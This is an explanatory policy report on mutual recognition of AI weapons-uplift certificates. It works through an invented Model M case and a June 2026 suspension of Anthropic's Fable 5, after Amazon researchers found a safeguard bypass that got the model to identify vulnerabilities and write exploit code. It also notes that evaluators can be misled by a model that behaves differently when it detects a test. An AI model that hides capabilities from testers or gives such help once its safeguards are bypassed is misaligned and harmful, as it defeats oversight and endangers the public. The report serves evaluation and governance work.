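# Suspending recognition of a foreign AI model certificate after weapons uplift is found

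## What it means to recognise another state's weapons-risk finding

Under mutual recognition, one state accepts the results of another state's product tests instead of repeating them. This is common in trade. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, an OECD working paper, counted more than 130 such agreements, most often for telecoms equipment, electronic goods and the manufacture of medicines. Governments have begun to test advanced AI models for the help they could give someone trying to build a weapon, and a few policy writers want states to recognise one another's findings on this too. If a state relies on a foreign institute's finding about a model its own residents are using, and the finding proves wrong, the state must decide what to do about the model, the institute and the government behind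 it.

### What the finding claims

Weapons uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone to make or use a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, compared with the tools they already have. A model that repeats a page of a chemistry textbook therefore gives no uplift to a person who owns the textbook, even if the page looks alarming.

The most direct way to measure uplift is a human uplift study. Researchers give the same task to people with the model and to people with only the usual tools, such as an internet search, and compare how far they get. Automated evaluation is easier to run at scale. The assessor gives the model a set of questions or tasks, and a program, often another language model, marks the answers. These tests show what a model knows or can do, but someone who understands the weapon in question must then judge whether that would get a real person past a real obstacle.

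The result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government testing bodies, warns that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to badly misestimate a model. Several pitfalls it describes would make a dangerous model look safe: a poorly suited prompt, refusals that hide the model's capabilities, a degraded copy on the server, or a model that behaves differently when something in the input suggests a test.

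A finding that a model "gives no serious help with weapons" means that testers who made a given level of effort failed to get more than a set amount of help from that particular model, beyond a chosen baseline. How much help counts as serious is partly a political matter. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests that each jurisdiction may rightly want to set its own risk thresholds, even where all of them agree on the evidence.

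### Four things a certificate can cover

A certificate for "Model M" could refer to the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds. A finding about the weights concerns what anyone who held them could extract after removing every protection. Most users only have access to a deployed system, in which the developer has added model safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) that stop the model from giving dangerous help. A finding that the deployed system is safe can be accurate even if the weights contain a great deal of dangerous knowledge, and it can stop being accurate once somebody works out how to get round the filters.

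In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) ask evaluators to distinguish a model's inherent harmful capabilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. NAAIMES likewise tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off, and what they did to bypass them. There is less agreement on how to test a whole system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates NAAIMES this year, listed this as an open question in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, although members agreed that whole systems should be tested.

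A certificate that omits the model's version and settings is hard to check a year later. Developers change models after release, sometimes without changing the name, and the company that hosts a model can also alter its behaviour. NAAIMES notes that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one allows shorter inputs or stores the weights at lower numerical precision.

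Readers of a finding are most likely to overlook its test method. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh observe that the same model can yield different conclusions under different risk classifications, benchmarks and red-team tasks (in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses). Two competent and honest institutes can therefore publish opposite findings about one model. A later report of uplift contradicts the original certificate only if both concern the same version of the model with the same safeguards in place, and the original method should have caught what the later one found.

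### How recognition differs from other cooperation

States already share information about AI risks, but the receiving state is free to ignore it. Australia and Britain have agreed to exchange expertise and do joint research, but the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) mentions no duty to accept each other's results. Thurnherr points out that members of the international network promised at its first meeting to share research findings and domestic test results only "as appropriate".

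Joint testing goes further, since several institutes work on the same problem. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise in which Singapore, Japan and Britain led tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes another on AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision), in which the EU's AI Office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests. This work improves methods and helps institutes get to know one another, but it creates no obligation about the next model.

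States can also adopt the same rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls this regulatory interoperability and defines it as the intentional overlap and consistency of rules between countries. But two governments with identical limits on weapons uplift could still each insist on running their own tests.

Recognition means that a product tested in one state does not have to be tested again in another. In the ordinary trade version, the exporting state designates laboratories that test goods against the *importing* state's requirements, and the importing state accepts their certificates. Correia de Brito and colleagues stress that the importing state gives up none of its safety objectives. It accepts only that a named foreign body is technically competent to check whether goods meet them. A much deeper form, in which a state admits a product because it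 is lawful where it was made, exists only inside the EU and between Australia and New Zealand. The AI proposals so far are about recognising evaluations, which puts them closer to the ordinary version.

The fit with weapons testing is awkward in two ways. First, a foreign laboratory can test to State A's requirements only if State A has written some down. Second, trade laboratories generally work to published standards, but much weapons testing has to stay secret. Thurnherr puts detailed evaluation methods in a "gray area" because a leak could show a malicious actor how to draw out the capability being tested for. Thurnherr also would not share pre-deployment results before release by default. In a piece summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute also favours withholding sensitive weapons datasets and details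 of successful attacks on safeguards. A recognising state may therefore have to accept a conclusion without seeing all the work behind it.

A signed agreement also does not guarantee recognition. The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States had six sector annexes. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that only two were operating by 2016, covering about a fifth of the trade the parties had expected. The annexes on medicines, medical devices and electrical goods did not work, despite political effort at the highest level.

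### Where things stand in late 2026

As far as the public record shows, no state has bound itself to accept another state's weapons-risk finding on an AI model. The most obvious source of such a duty would be the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI says its guidance is meant to make evaluations more comparable. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the US aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Neither account mentions accepting another member's results.

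The network's published practice also does not cover everything a weapons certificate would need. The July 2026 guide covers automated evaluations and explicitly leaves out human uplift studies, tests of model safeguards, assessments that need specialist expertise, and the interpretation of results. Members may address these in later documents. For now, two institutes could both follow the guide exactly and still have no agreed way to decide whether a score amounts to serious help with a weapon.

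Bilateral ties are little different. The British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) comes closest in wording. Under it, the two countries will develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate AI security practices. This covers practices rather than findings, and the partners have promised only to explore coordinated evaluations.

A more basic gap is that there is hardly anything to recognise. Britain's institute is probably the best known of the government testers, yet Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel a company to hand over a model and depends on goodwill. Foreign governments can also interfere. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report that Washington had asked developers to withhold unreleased models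 from the institute, and then changed its mind. The think tank CEPA observes that the institute also cannot impose its decisions on governments or companies.

In the United States the main commitments are voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the White House's October document with leading AI companies as a path towards self-regulation. Developers have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, but an auditor's report to a company is not a state's finding. Congress may change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up an evaluation regime, and each would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Of the measures now in prospect, that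 approval comes closest to a certificate another state could recognise, but all three bills were still pending in early December.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, under the Commission's supervision. The accompanying code of practice calls for those evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but no public body certifies that the model is free of weapons uplift.

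Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026. They found that fewer than 30 per cent, so seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement". The number with arrangements for recognising another state's weapons-risk findings is probably lower, because the indicator combines three things and covers AI certification in general.

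Still, political demand for firmer arrangements is growing. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release, common standards and possibly an international body to verify compliance. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

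### Who wants recognition, and the main doubt

The fullest proposal comes from Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), he proposes that Congress create an independent agency to review advanced models before release, with the power to order emergency reviews afterwards. The agency and US allies would recognise each other's security evaluations. He argues that the advanced models allies use are overwhelmingly American, and that most allied institutes lack the model access, computing power and security-cleared staff to review them. Recognition would also spare companies a separate approval in every country. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* makes a more modest proposal for a transatlantic working group on advanced AI, attached to the cybersecurity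 recognition agreement that Washington and Brussels have said they will pursue.

Rasser himself raises the main doubt, which is why allies would trust a review led by the United States. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to take two of its models offline worldwide, and he accepts that allies increasingly see American export controls as unpredictable and as a weapon. The US testing centre has roughly 30 staff, and the commerce secretary can dismiss its head at will. To address the doubt, he proposes a law with fixed terms of office, written findings and court review. That might well make American decisions more predictable, but it does less to show that the findings are right. By his own account most allies could not check them, and the states with most to gain from recognition would be the least able to notice a mistake.

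Proposals also differ on sequence. Rasser would start with recognition and agree common test standards afterwards. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would start with exchanges on method and joint evaluations, and only gradually explore recognising results. The slower order looks safer because findings on uplift depend so much on elicitation. A state that recognises results before agreeing on methods cannot easily tell whether another state's test is flawed or just uses a different method.

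### The case of Model M

In this invented case, a developer in State B, the certifying state, builds Model M. State B's institute, the assessment body, tests the model, finds that it gives no serious help with weapons, and issues a certificate. State A, the recognising state, has a mutual recognition agreement with State B, so it accepts the certificate without retesting the model and lets companies and the public use Model M. Some months later, while studying something else, State A's own institute reports that Model M gives a user substantial help towards a biological weapon.

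If the report is right, State A can restrict Model M. It needs only evidence about Model M to do so. State B's institute may have made no mistake, since the developer may have updated the model after the test, or somebody may have found a way past its safeguards.

A single sound result about Model M can justify restricting that model within days, but it does not by itself justify distrusting State B's institute or State B's whole system. Distrusting the institute is a separate step that requires evidence of a fault likely to recur, such as habitually weak elicitation, and it casts doubt on every other model the institute has certified, including safe ones. Distrusting the whole system goes further and rejects how State B chooses, supervises and corrects its assessment bodies, so even a certificate from another, blameless laboratory there no longer counts.

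## Checking a report of uplift before acting on it

State A's institute found its result while studying something else, so the first report is likely to be rough, perhaps a few transcripts and one team's judgement that the answers would help somebody build a weapon. Before State A acts, the institute has to establish whether another team gets the same result, which version of Model M produced it, whether the testers had to bypass the model's safeguards, and how much the answers add to what a person could already find elsewhere. A team with access to the model can probably settle all but the last of these within days.

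### Repeating the result

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an alarming transcript might be typical of Model M or might be the one success in five hundred attempts. The institute should therefore run the same prompts many times and report how often the dangerous answer appears. A second team should then repeat the work from the written record alone. Somebody who knows the weapon should also check that the answers are correct, because a fluent protocol can look frightening even when it is wrong.

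The record also has to identify the model version, the company hosting it and the settings. If the developer has updated Model M since State B's institute tested it, State A should test both versions. If only the new one is still available, State A can restrict that version but can conclude very little about the certificate. Finding out why the first assessment missed the problem takes a larger set of repeat tests, which State A can run later.

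How the testers got past the model's safeguards matters as much as which version they tested. If Model M helps an ordinary user who simply asks, the safeguards do not work for that request. If it helps only after a bypass, State A needs to know how hard the bypass is to find and use. If it helps only when the testers switch the safeguards off, the public may be in little danger for now.

Published studies are easy to misread because they differ in whether the models tested had safeguards in place. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave people models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Their study therefore measures what the models could contribute without those restrictions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*,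 left safeguards in place, and 89.6 per cent of their participants still reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information, which gives some indication of how deployed systems behave.

### Why the result needs a comparison

Uplift is the difference a model makes to what people can do, so it can't be measured from the model's answers alone. Hong and colleagues, for example, ran a trial that randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could search the internet but could not use language models. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the samples did not know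 which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

The value of the control group is clearest in one of the three, growing human cells. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The models can therefore account for at most 13.5 percentage points of the success rate, and even that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. An evaluator who had watched only the group with models might well have reported that two-thirds of the novices learned from AI a skill that people usually learn from a mentor.

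Treating the trial as proof of safety would be just as wrong. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of doing so. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and models have improved a great deal since. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

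A newer and larger trial supports the same point about comparison. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 people with at most modest scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had only public tools such as a search engine, some had a pre-release model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tools each writer had used.

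The team decided in advance that "material uplift" meant a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people writing a new plan and for people revising an old one. In every field, experts rated some of the model's instruction as equal to their own, from 19 per cent of cases in biology to 69 per cent in chemistry. Yet only the radiological plans met the standard. A tester who checked only whether the answers read like an expert's would have reported all four fields as dangerous.

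The developers then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer crossed the thresholds when retested. Amazon's own staff took part in the study. Nobody carried the plans out, so the grades are experts' estimates of what would have happened. The design is still useful for State A to copy, because nobody could move the thresholds after seeing the results.

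Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice work.

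These results conflict less than they appear to. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, interprets them as a sign that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. A report that Model M gives "substantial help towards a biological weapon" therefore needs to specify the stage it helps with. A model may help a novice greatly with a design problem and still leave them unable to do the laboratory work.

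State A also has to decide whose abilities to test. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. According to the review, people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask sharper questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. A trial that recruits only novices could miss the users State A should worry about most.

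Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory, but State A will want to decide within days. A quicker substitute is to give the same prompts to other models. If several freely available models give equally good answers, Model M adds little to what an attacker already has. If none of them does, State A has good reason to act before any human trial begins.

Comparing the model with other models shows whether the same help is available elsewhere, but not whether that help would get a real person any further. It can also hide a general rise in danger, because if every leading model can do something it should not, each looks harmless beside the others. Only a comparison with people who have no model at all would reveal the problem. I would not use one baseline for every purpose here.

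State A should judge State B's certificate against the baseline that State B's institute used. It should compare the model with the tools people can get today when judging whether a restriction would prevent anyone from getting the help. The two comparisons can give different answers, and a certificate can be wrong even when restricting the model would achieve little.

### The June 2026 suspension

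The nearest real case depended largely on this comparison. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic rates that model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

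In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and its own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. It says none found a "universal jailbreak", a bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company also says it stated at launch that it did not expect perfect resistance to narrower bypasses.

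Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a bypass within days. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including other companies', worried him.

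On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The two sides describe that day differently. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company got a 90-minute deadline and no earlier warning of a national security threat. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and used export controls as a last resort. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix or withdraw the model.

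The formal order reached Anthropic at 5.21 that afternoon, in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's quotation from it. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

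Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters account relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. This was not obviously the reason Amazon had supplied. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he cited a rule on military-intelligence uses without explaining which of those uses the models made possible. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

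The administration also had other worries. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the June order. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access with it. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much of the decision rested on the bypass. This limits the lessons that can be drawn from the decision, because evidence about who has access to a model does not show that its safeguards fail.

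Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disputed how much uplift it gave. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it says that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It then tried to reproduce the single exploit demonstration on eight other models, and all eight produced it. Five were Anthropic's own older or smaller models, two were from OpenAI, and one, Kimi K2.7, was from another developer. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as not cutting-edge.

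The government had an answer to this but never set it out in full. Nolan reports that an official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that more serious bypasses would follow. On this view, the exploit itself hardly mattered, because Amazon had found a way past the safeguards on a model far more capable than the eight that Anthropic used for comparison.

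Comparing outputs cannot settle that argument. A better test would push the same technique as far as possible and check whether it ever produces something the weaker models cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos and gave access only to routine defensive work, which its filters had been blocking as a precaution. That is plausible, and its eight-model comparison is good evidence about what Amazon demonstrated. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and neither side has published an independent test of how much the bypass could unlock.

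Access to the models returned in stages. Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a listed group of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and judged that appropriate safeguards were in place. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he relied on an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. Public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

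In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is the company's account of CAISI's view, and a fuller statement from CAISI would be stronger evidence.

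The government's later testimony makes that gap clearer. S&P Global (2026) reports that members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, at a July hearing. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's function. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said none was required.

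If CAISI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see how its assessment supported pulling the model. It may have reached a different view before 12 June, or it may have assessed the underlying model's capabilities rather than the safeguards. Without a published finding, outsiders cannot tell. Rasser similarly complains that officials acted on a competitor's private report with no independent validation and no public written record. State A could avoid most of these problems by writing down, before it acts, what it tested, what it compared the result with and which danger the restriction is meant to reduce. This need not take long, and a partner government will ask for it anyway.

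### Scoring how serious a bypass is

Anthropic concluded that governments and companies lack a common way to judge how severe a bypass is. It has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. *Redeploying Fable 5* proposes scoring each bypass on four criteria. The first two cover what an attacker gains, and the other two cover how soon the bypass could become a real-world problem.

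| Criterion | Low score | High score | What State A would need to find out about Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, do the same | The bypass greatly speeds up even experts | How other models answer the same prompts, and later how people perform with and without Model M |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow target | It works for many different tasks | Whether the technique also works for other agents and other stages of the work |
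| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | How often it succeeds, and how much practical work remains afterwards |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge to find | It is already widely known online | Whether anyone has published it or used it |

Suppose State A's institute finds that Model M gives correct and detailed help with one difficult stage of making a biological weapon. No other available model helps nearly as much. A specialist needed several days to find the bypass, it works about one time in ten, and there is no sign that anyone else knows of it. Model M would score high on capability gain and low on everything else.

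That pattern might justify a patch and some monitoring for a software flaw, but it is less reassuring for a biological weapon. None of the four criteria measures how much harm a successful attack would cause. They measure breadth by counting the distinct tasks a bypass unlocks, but one route to a dangerous pathogen could do more harm than a hundred minor exploits. Anthropic mentions attacks on power grids and banks as an example of the most severe class, so the drafters have thought about consequences, but State A would have to assess those consequences separately.

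The scheme also assumes there is a bypass to score. Model M might give the same help to anyone who asks, because its developer never trained it to refuse that kind of request. Ease and discoverability would then get the worst possible scores, and it would be more useful to find out why nobody had noticed. The criteria don't cover whether a fix is possible, either. Anthropic could add a filter because it controlled access to Fable 5. If Model M's developer has published the weights, users can run copies that no later filter will reach, so the same score means a much more serious problem.

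The scores have two further gaps that affect how State A should use them. They don't reflect the strength of the evidence, so a result that two teams have reproduced could receive the same score as a result from a single transcript. State A should therefore report its confidence separately. The scores also don't address the government's worry in June that a minor bypass might be an early sign of a major one, because capability gain measures only what the present technique makes possible, not what a better one might.

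The draft has no published rule yet for combining the scores, and the companies writing it would have their products judged by it. Anthropic calls it a work in progress and has invited other companies to join. For now, it is most useful to State A as a list of things to find out. Discoverability needs particular care because State A can raise that score by publishing too much about how the bypass works.

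### Where the American case differs from Model M

The United States acted against an American company's models and did not have to withdraw recognition of a foreign certificate to do so. AISI had helped to test Fable 5, but the US government had no duty to accept its findings and, as far as the public record shows, did not judge them. State A, by contrast, would be restricting a product from another country after accepting that country's assurance that it was safe.

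State A would also have less power over the developer than the US government had over Anthropic. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days of the order and spent the following weeks working with officials on a new filter. Model M's developer, however, answers to State B. State A can close its own market, but it may need State B's help to get older versions, usage records or a copy without safeguards, and it would be asking for that help while questioning State B's work.

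The type of weapon also changes the standard of proof. Amazon's researchers made a claim about software, which Anthropic could check by running the same task on other models. Nobody can check a claim about a biological weapon by building one, so State A will have to rely on partial laboratory tasks, written plans and expert judgement. These leave more room for honest disagreement with State B.

Even a well-reproduced bypass might not disprove a certificate, depending on what the certificate claims. If AISI had certified only that its testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, Amazon's result would not have contradicted it. But a single reproducible demonstration would have disproved a certificate stating that the safeguards would stop the model from writing any exploit code.

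## Restricting the model at once under a safeguard clause

State A can restrict Model M before it knows whether State B's certificate was wrong. Recognition agreements usually contain a safeguard clause, which lets a state restrict a dangerous product at once, even if the product is certified.

Safeguard clauses exist partly because a product can turn out to be dangerous through no fault of the laboratory that tested it. It also takes time to prove that a laboratory is incompetent, and few governments would sign an agreement that made them leave a dangerous product on sale in the meantime. Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, long before investigations into its certification were complete.

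### Article 15 of the EU–US agreement

A safeguard clause can require little of the state using it. Article 15(2) of the 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States applies whenever a regulator "ascertains that a product may" compromise the health or safety of people in its territory, or fail to meet a legal requirement within the scope of the relevant sector annex. The regulator has to establish only that harm or non-compliance is possible, and the agreement sets no standard of proof.

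The regulator may then take "all appropriate and immediate measures". The examples given are withdrawing the product from the market, banning its sale, restricting its movement, recalling it and prohibiting imports. For Model M, the equivalent might be ordering the developer to stop serving users in State A, or to serve only approved laboratories.

The regulator can restrict the model without consulting the other side or getting its consent. It must inform its counterpart and the other government within fifteen days of acting and give its reasons, which concern the product. To suspend the laboratory as well, it must use a separate and more demanding procedure.

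Fifteen days is too long to wait when a model may help with a biological weapon. State A has good reason to tell State B the same day, because a user in any country could make a pathogen that eventually reaches State A, and State B may be able to order the developer to fix the model everywhere.

The clause has other weaknesses as a template. It neither limits how long a restriction lasts nor requires a review, so a measure based on a mistaken report could last for years. Written reasons for a restriction could also reveal how to get dangerous help from the model. Article 17 of the agreement protects trade secrets and information about ongoing investigations, and lets a party mark what it considers exempt from disclosure, but it was not written to protect weapons knowledge. An AI agreement would need a stricter secrecy rule and a statement that a model running on a server abroad counts as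 a product.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides authority between EU members and the European Commission, so State A could not invoke it against State B, but it is the most detailed example of a law for taking AI off a market. The Act treats an AI system, such as a chatbot, separately from the general-purpose model it runs on, which affects who can act and how fast.

The ordinary procedure for a risky system starts under *Article 79*, as the European Commission publishes it. A national authority with sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The authority imposes provisional measures only if the company fails to do so, and must then notify the Commission and the other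 member states.

The law treats the national measure as justified if nobody objects within three months. If there is an objection, *Article 81* of the Commission's text gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide. If the Commission upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise, the first state must lift its measure. The Commission also has to take the matter up under the EU's standards law if the fault lay in a shared technical standard. That would be useful for Model M, because State B's institute might have followed an agreed test perfectly and still missed the uplift.

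This procedure is slower than Article 15(2), and it depends on finding a breach. *Article 82* of the Commission's text comes closer to what State A needs, because it covers systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the law. The authority can order the company to remove the risk by a deadline, and must tell the Commission and the other states immediately. However, Article 82 applies only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category for sensitive uses such as biometric identification. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the main requirements for those systems do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

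The other two procedures are of little help. Article 80 (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 80*) lets an authority challenge a company's claim that its system is not high-risk. *Article 83* of the Commission's text covers paperwork problems, such as a missing safety mark or registration. A general chatbot that helps with a biological weapon could therefore fall outside all of the procedures, because it may not be high-risk and may break no rule that applies to it as a system.

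The July amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which would include Model M's own chatbot. The office must notify a country's national authority before restricting such a system there. A national authority that suspects a breach can send the office a reasoned request, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

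That request has to go through the country's designated contact point. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of theirs by March 2026, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, citing a European Parliament briefing. More may have done so since. National authorities generally remain responsible for systems that other companies build on Model M, so two authorities might have to act on the same fault.

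Acting against the model itself is more promising. *Article 92* of the Commission's text allows the AI Office, after consulting a board of member states, to evaluate a general-purpose model for systemic risk. The European Commission defines this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, and a biological weapon would plainly fit that definition. The Commission can request access to the model through the developer's programming interface or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts.

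Article 93 of the Commission's text allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but the paragraph on restricting or withdrawing a model does not mention an evaluation. On a plain reading, the Commission could therefore act on strong outside evidence in an urgent case, although a court might expect it to have checked that evidence first.

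Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to back a request to a developer with a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers have procedural rights, including those in the EU's general product-surveillance law, according to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Under that law a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond, but in urgent cases an authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

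Article 93 sets no timetable. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the Commission's draft rules on evaluations and fines provided for interim measures in urgent cases, but the final rules may not have kept that provision. They took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Staffing may limit the Commission's speed more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

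### What World Trade Organization rules allow

If State A and State B both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), a restriction on Model M may also have to comply with trade law. The applicable rules depend mainly on whether the model counts as a good or a service, and WTO members have never agreed on how to classify products delivered electronically.

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade normally requires members to publish a new technical rule in draft and take comments. Articles 2.10 and 5.7 let them skip those steps when an urgent problem of safety, health, environmental protection or national security arises or threatens to arise. They must then notify the other members immediately, explain the urgency and consider comments afterwards. State A might rely on these articles if it wrote a new rule for laboratory machines with Model M built in. Because the agreement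 covers goods, State A probably could not rely on them for a model that its residents reach over the internet.

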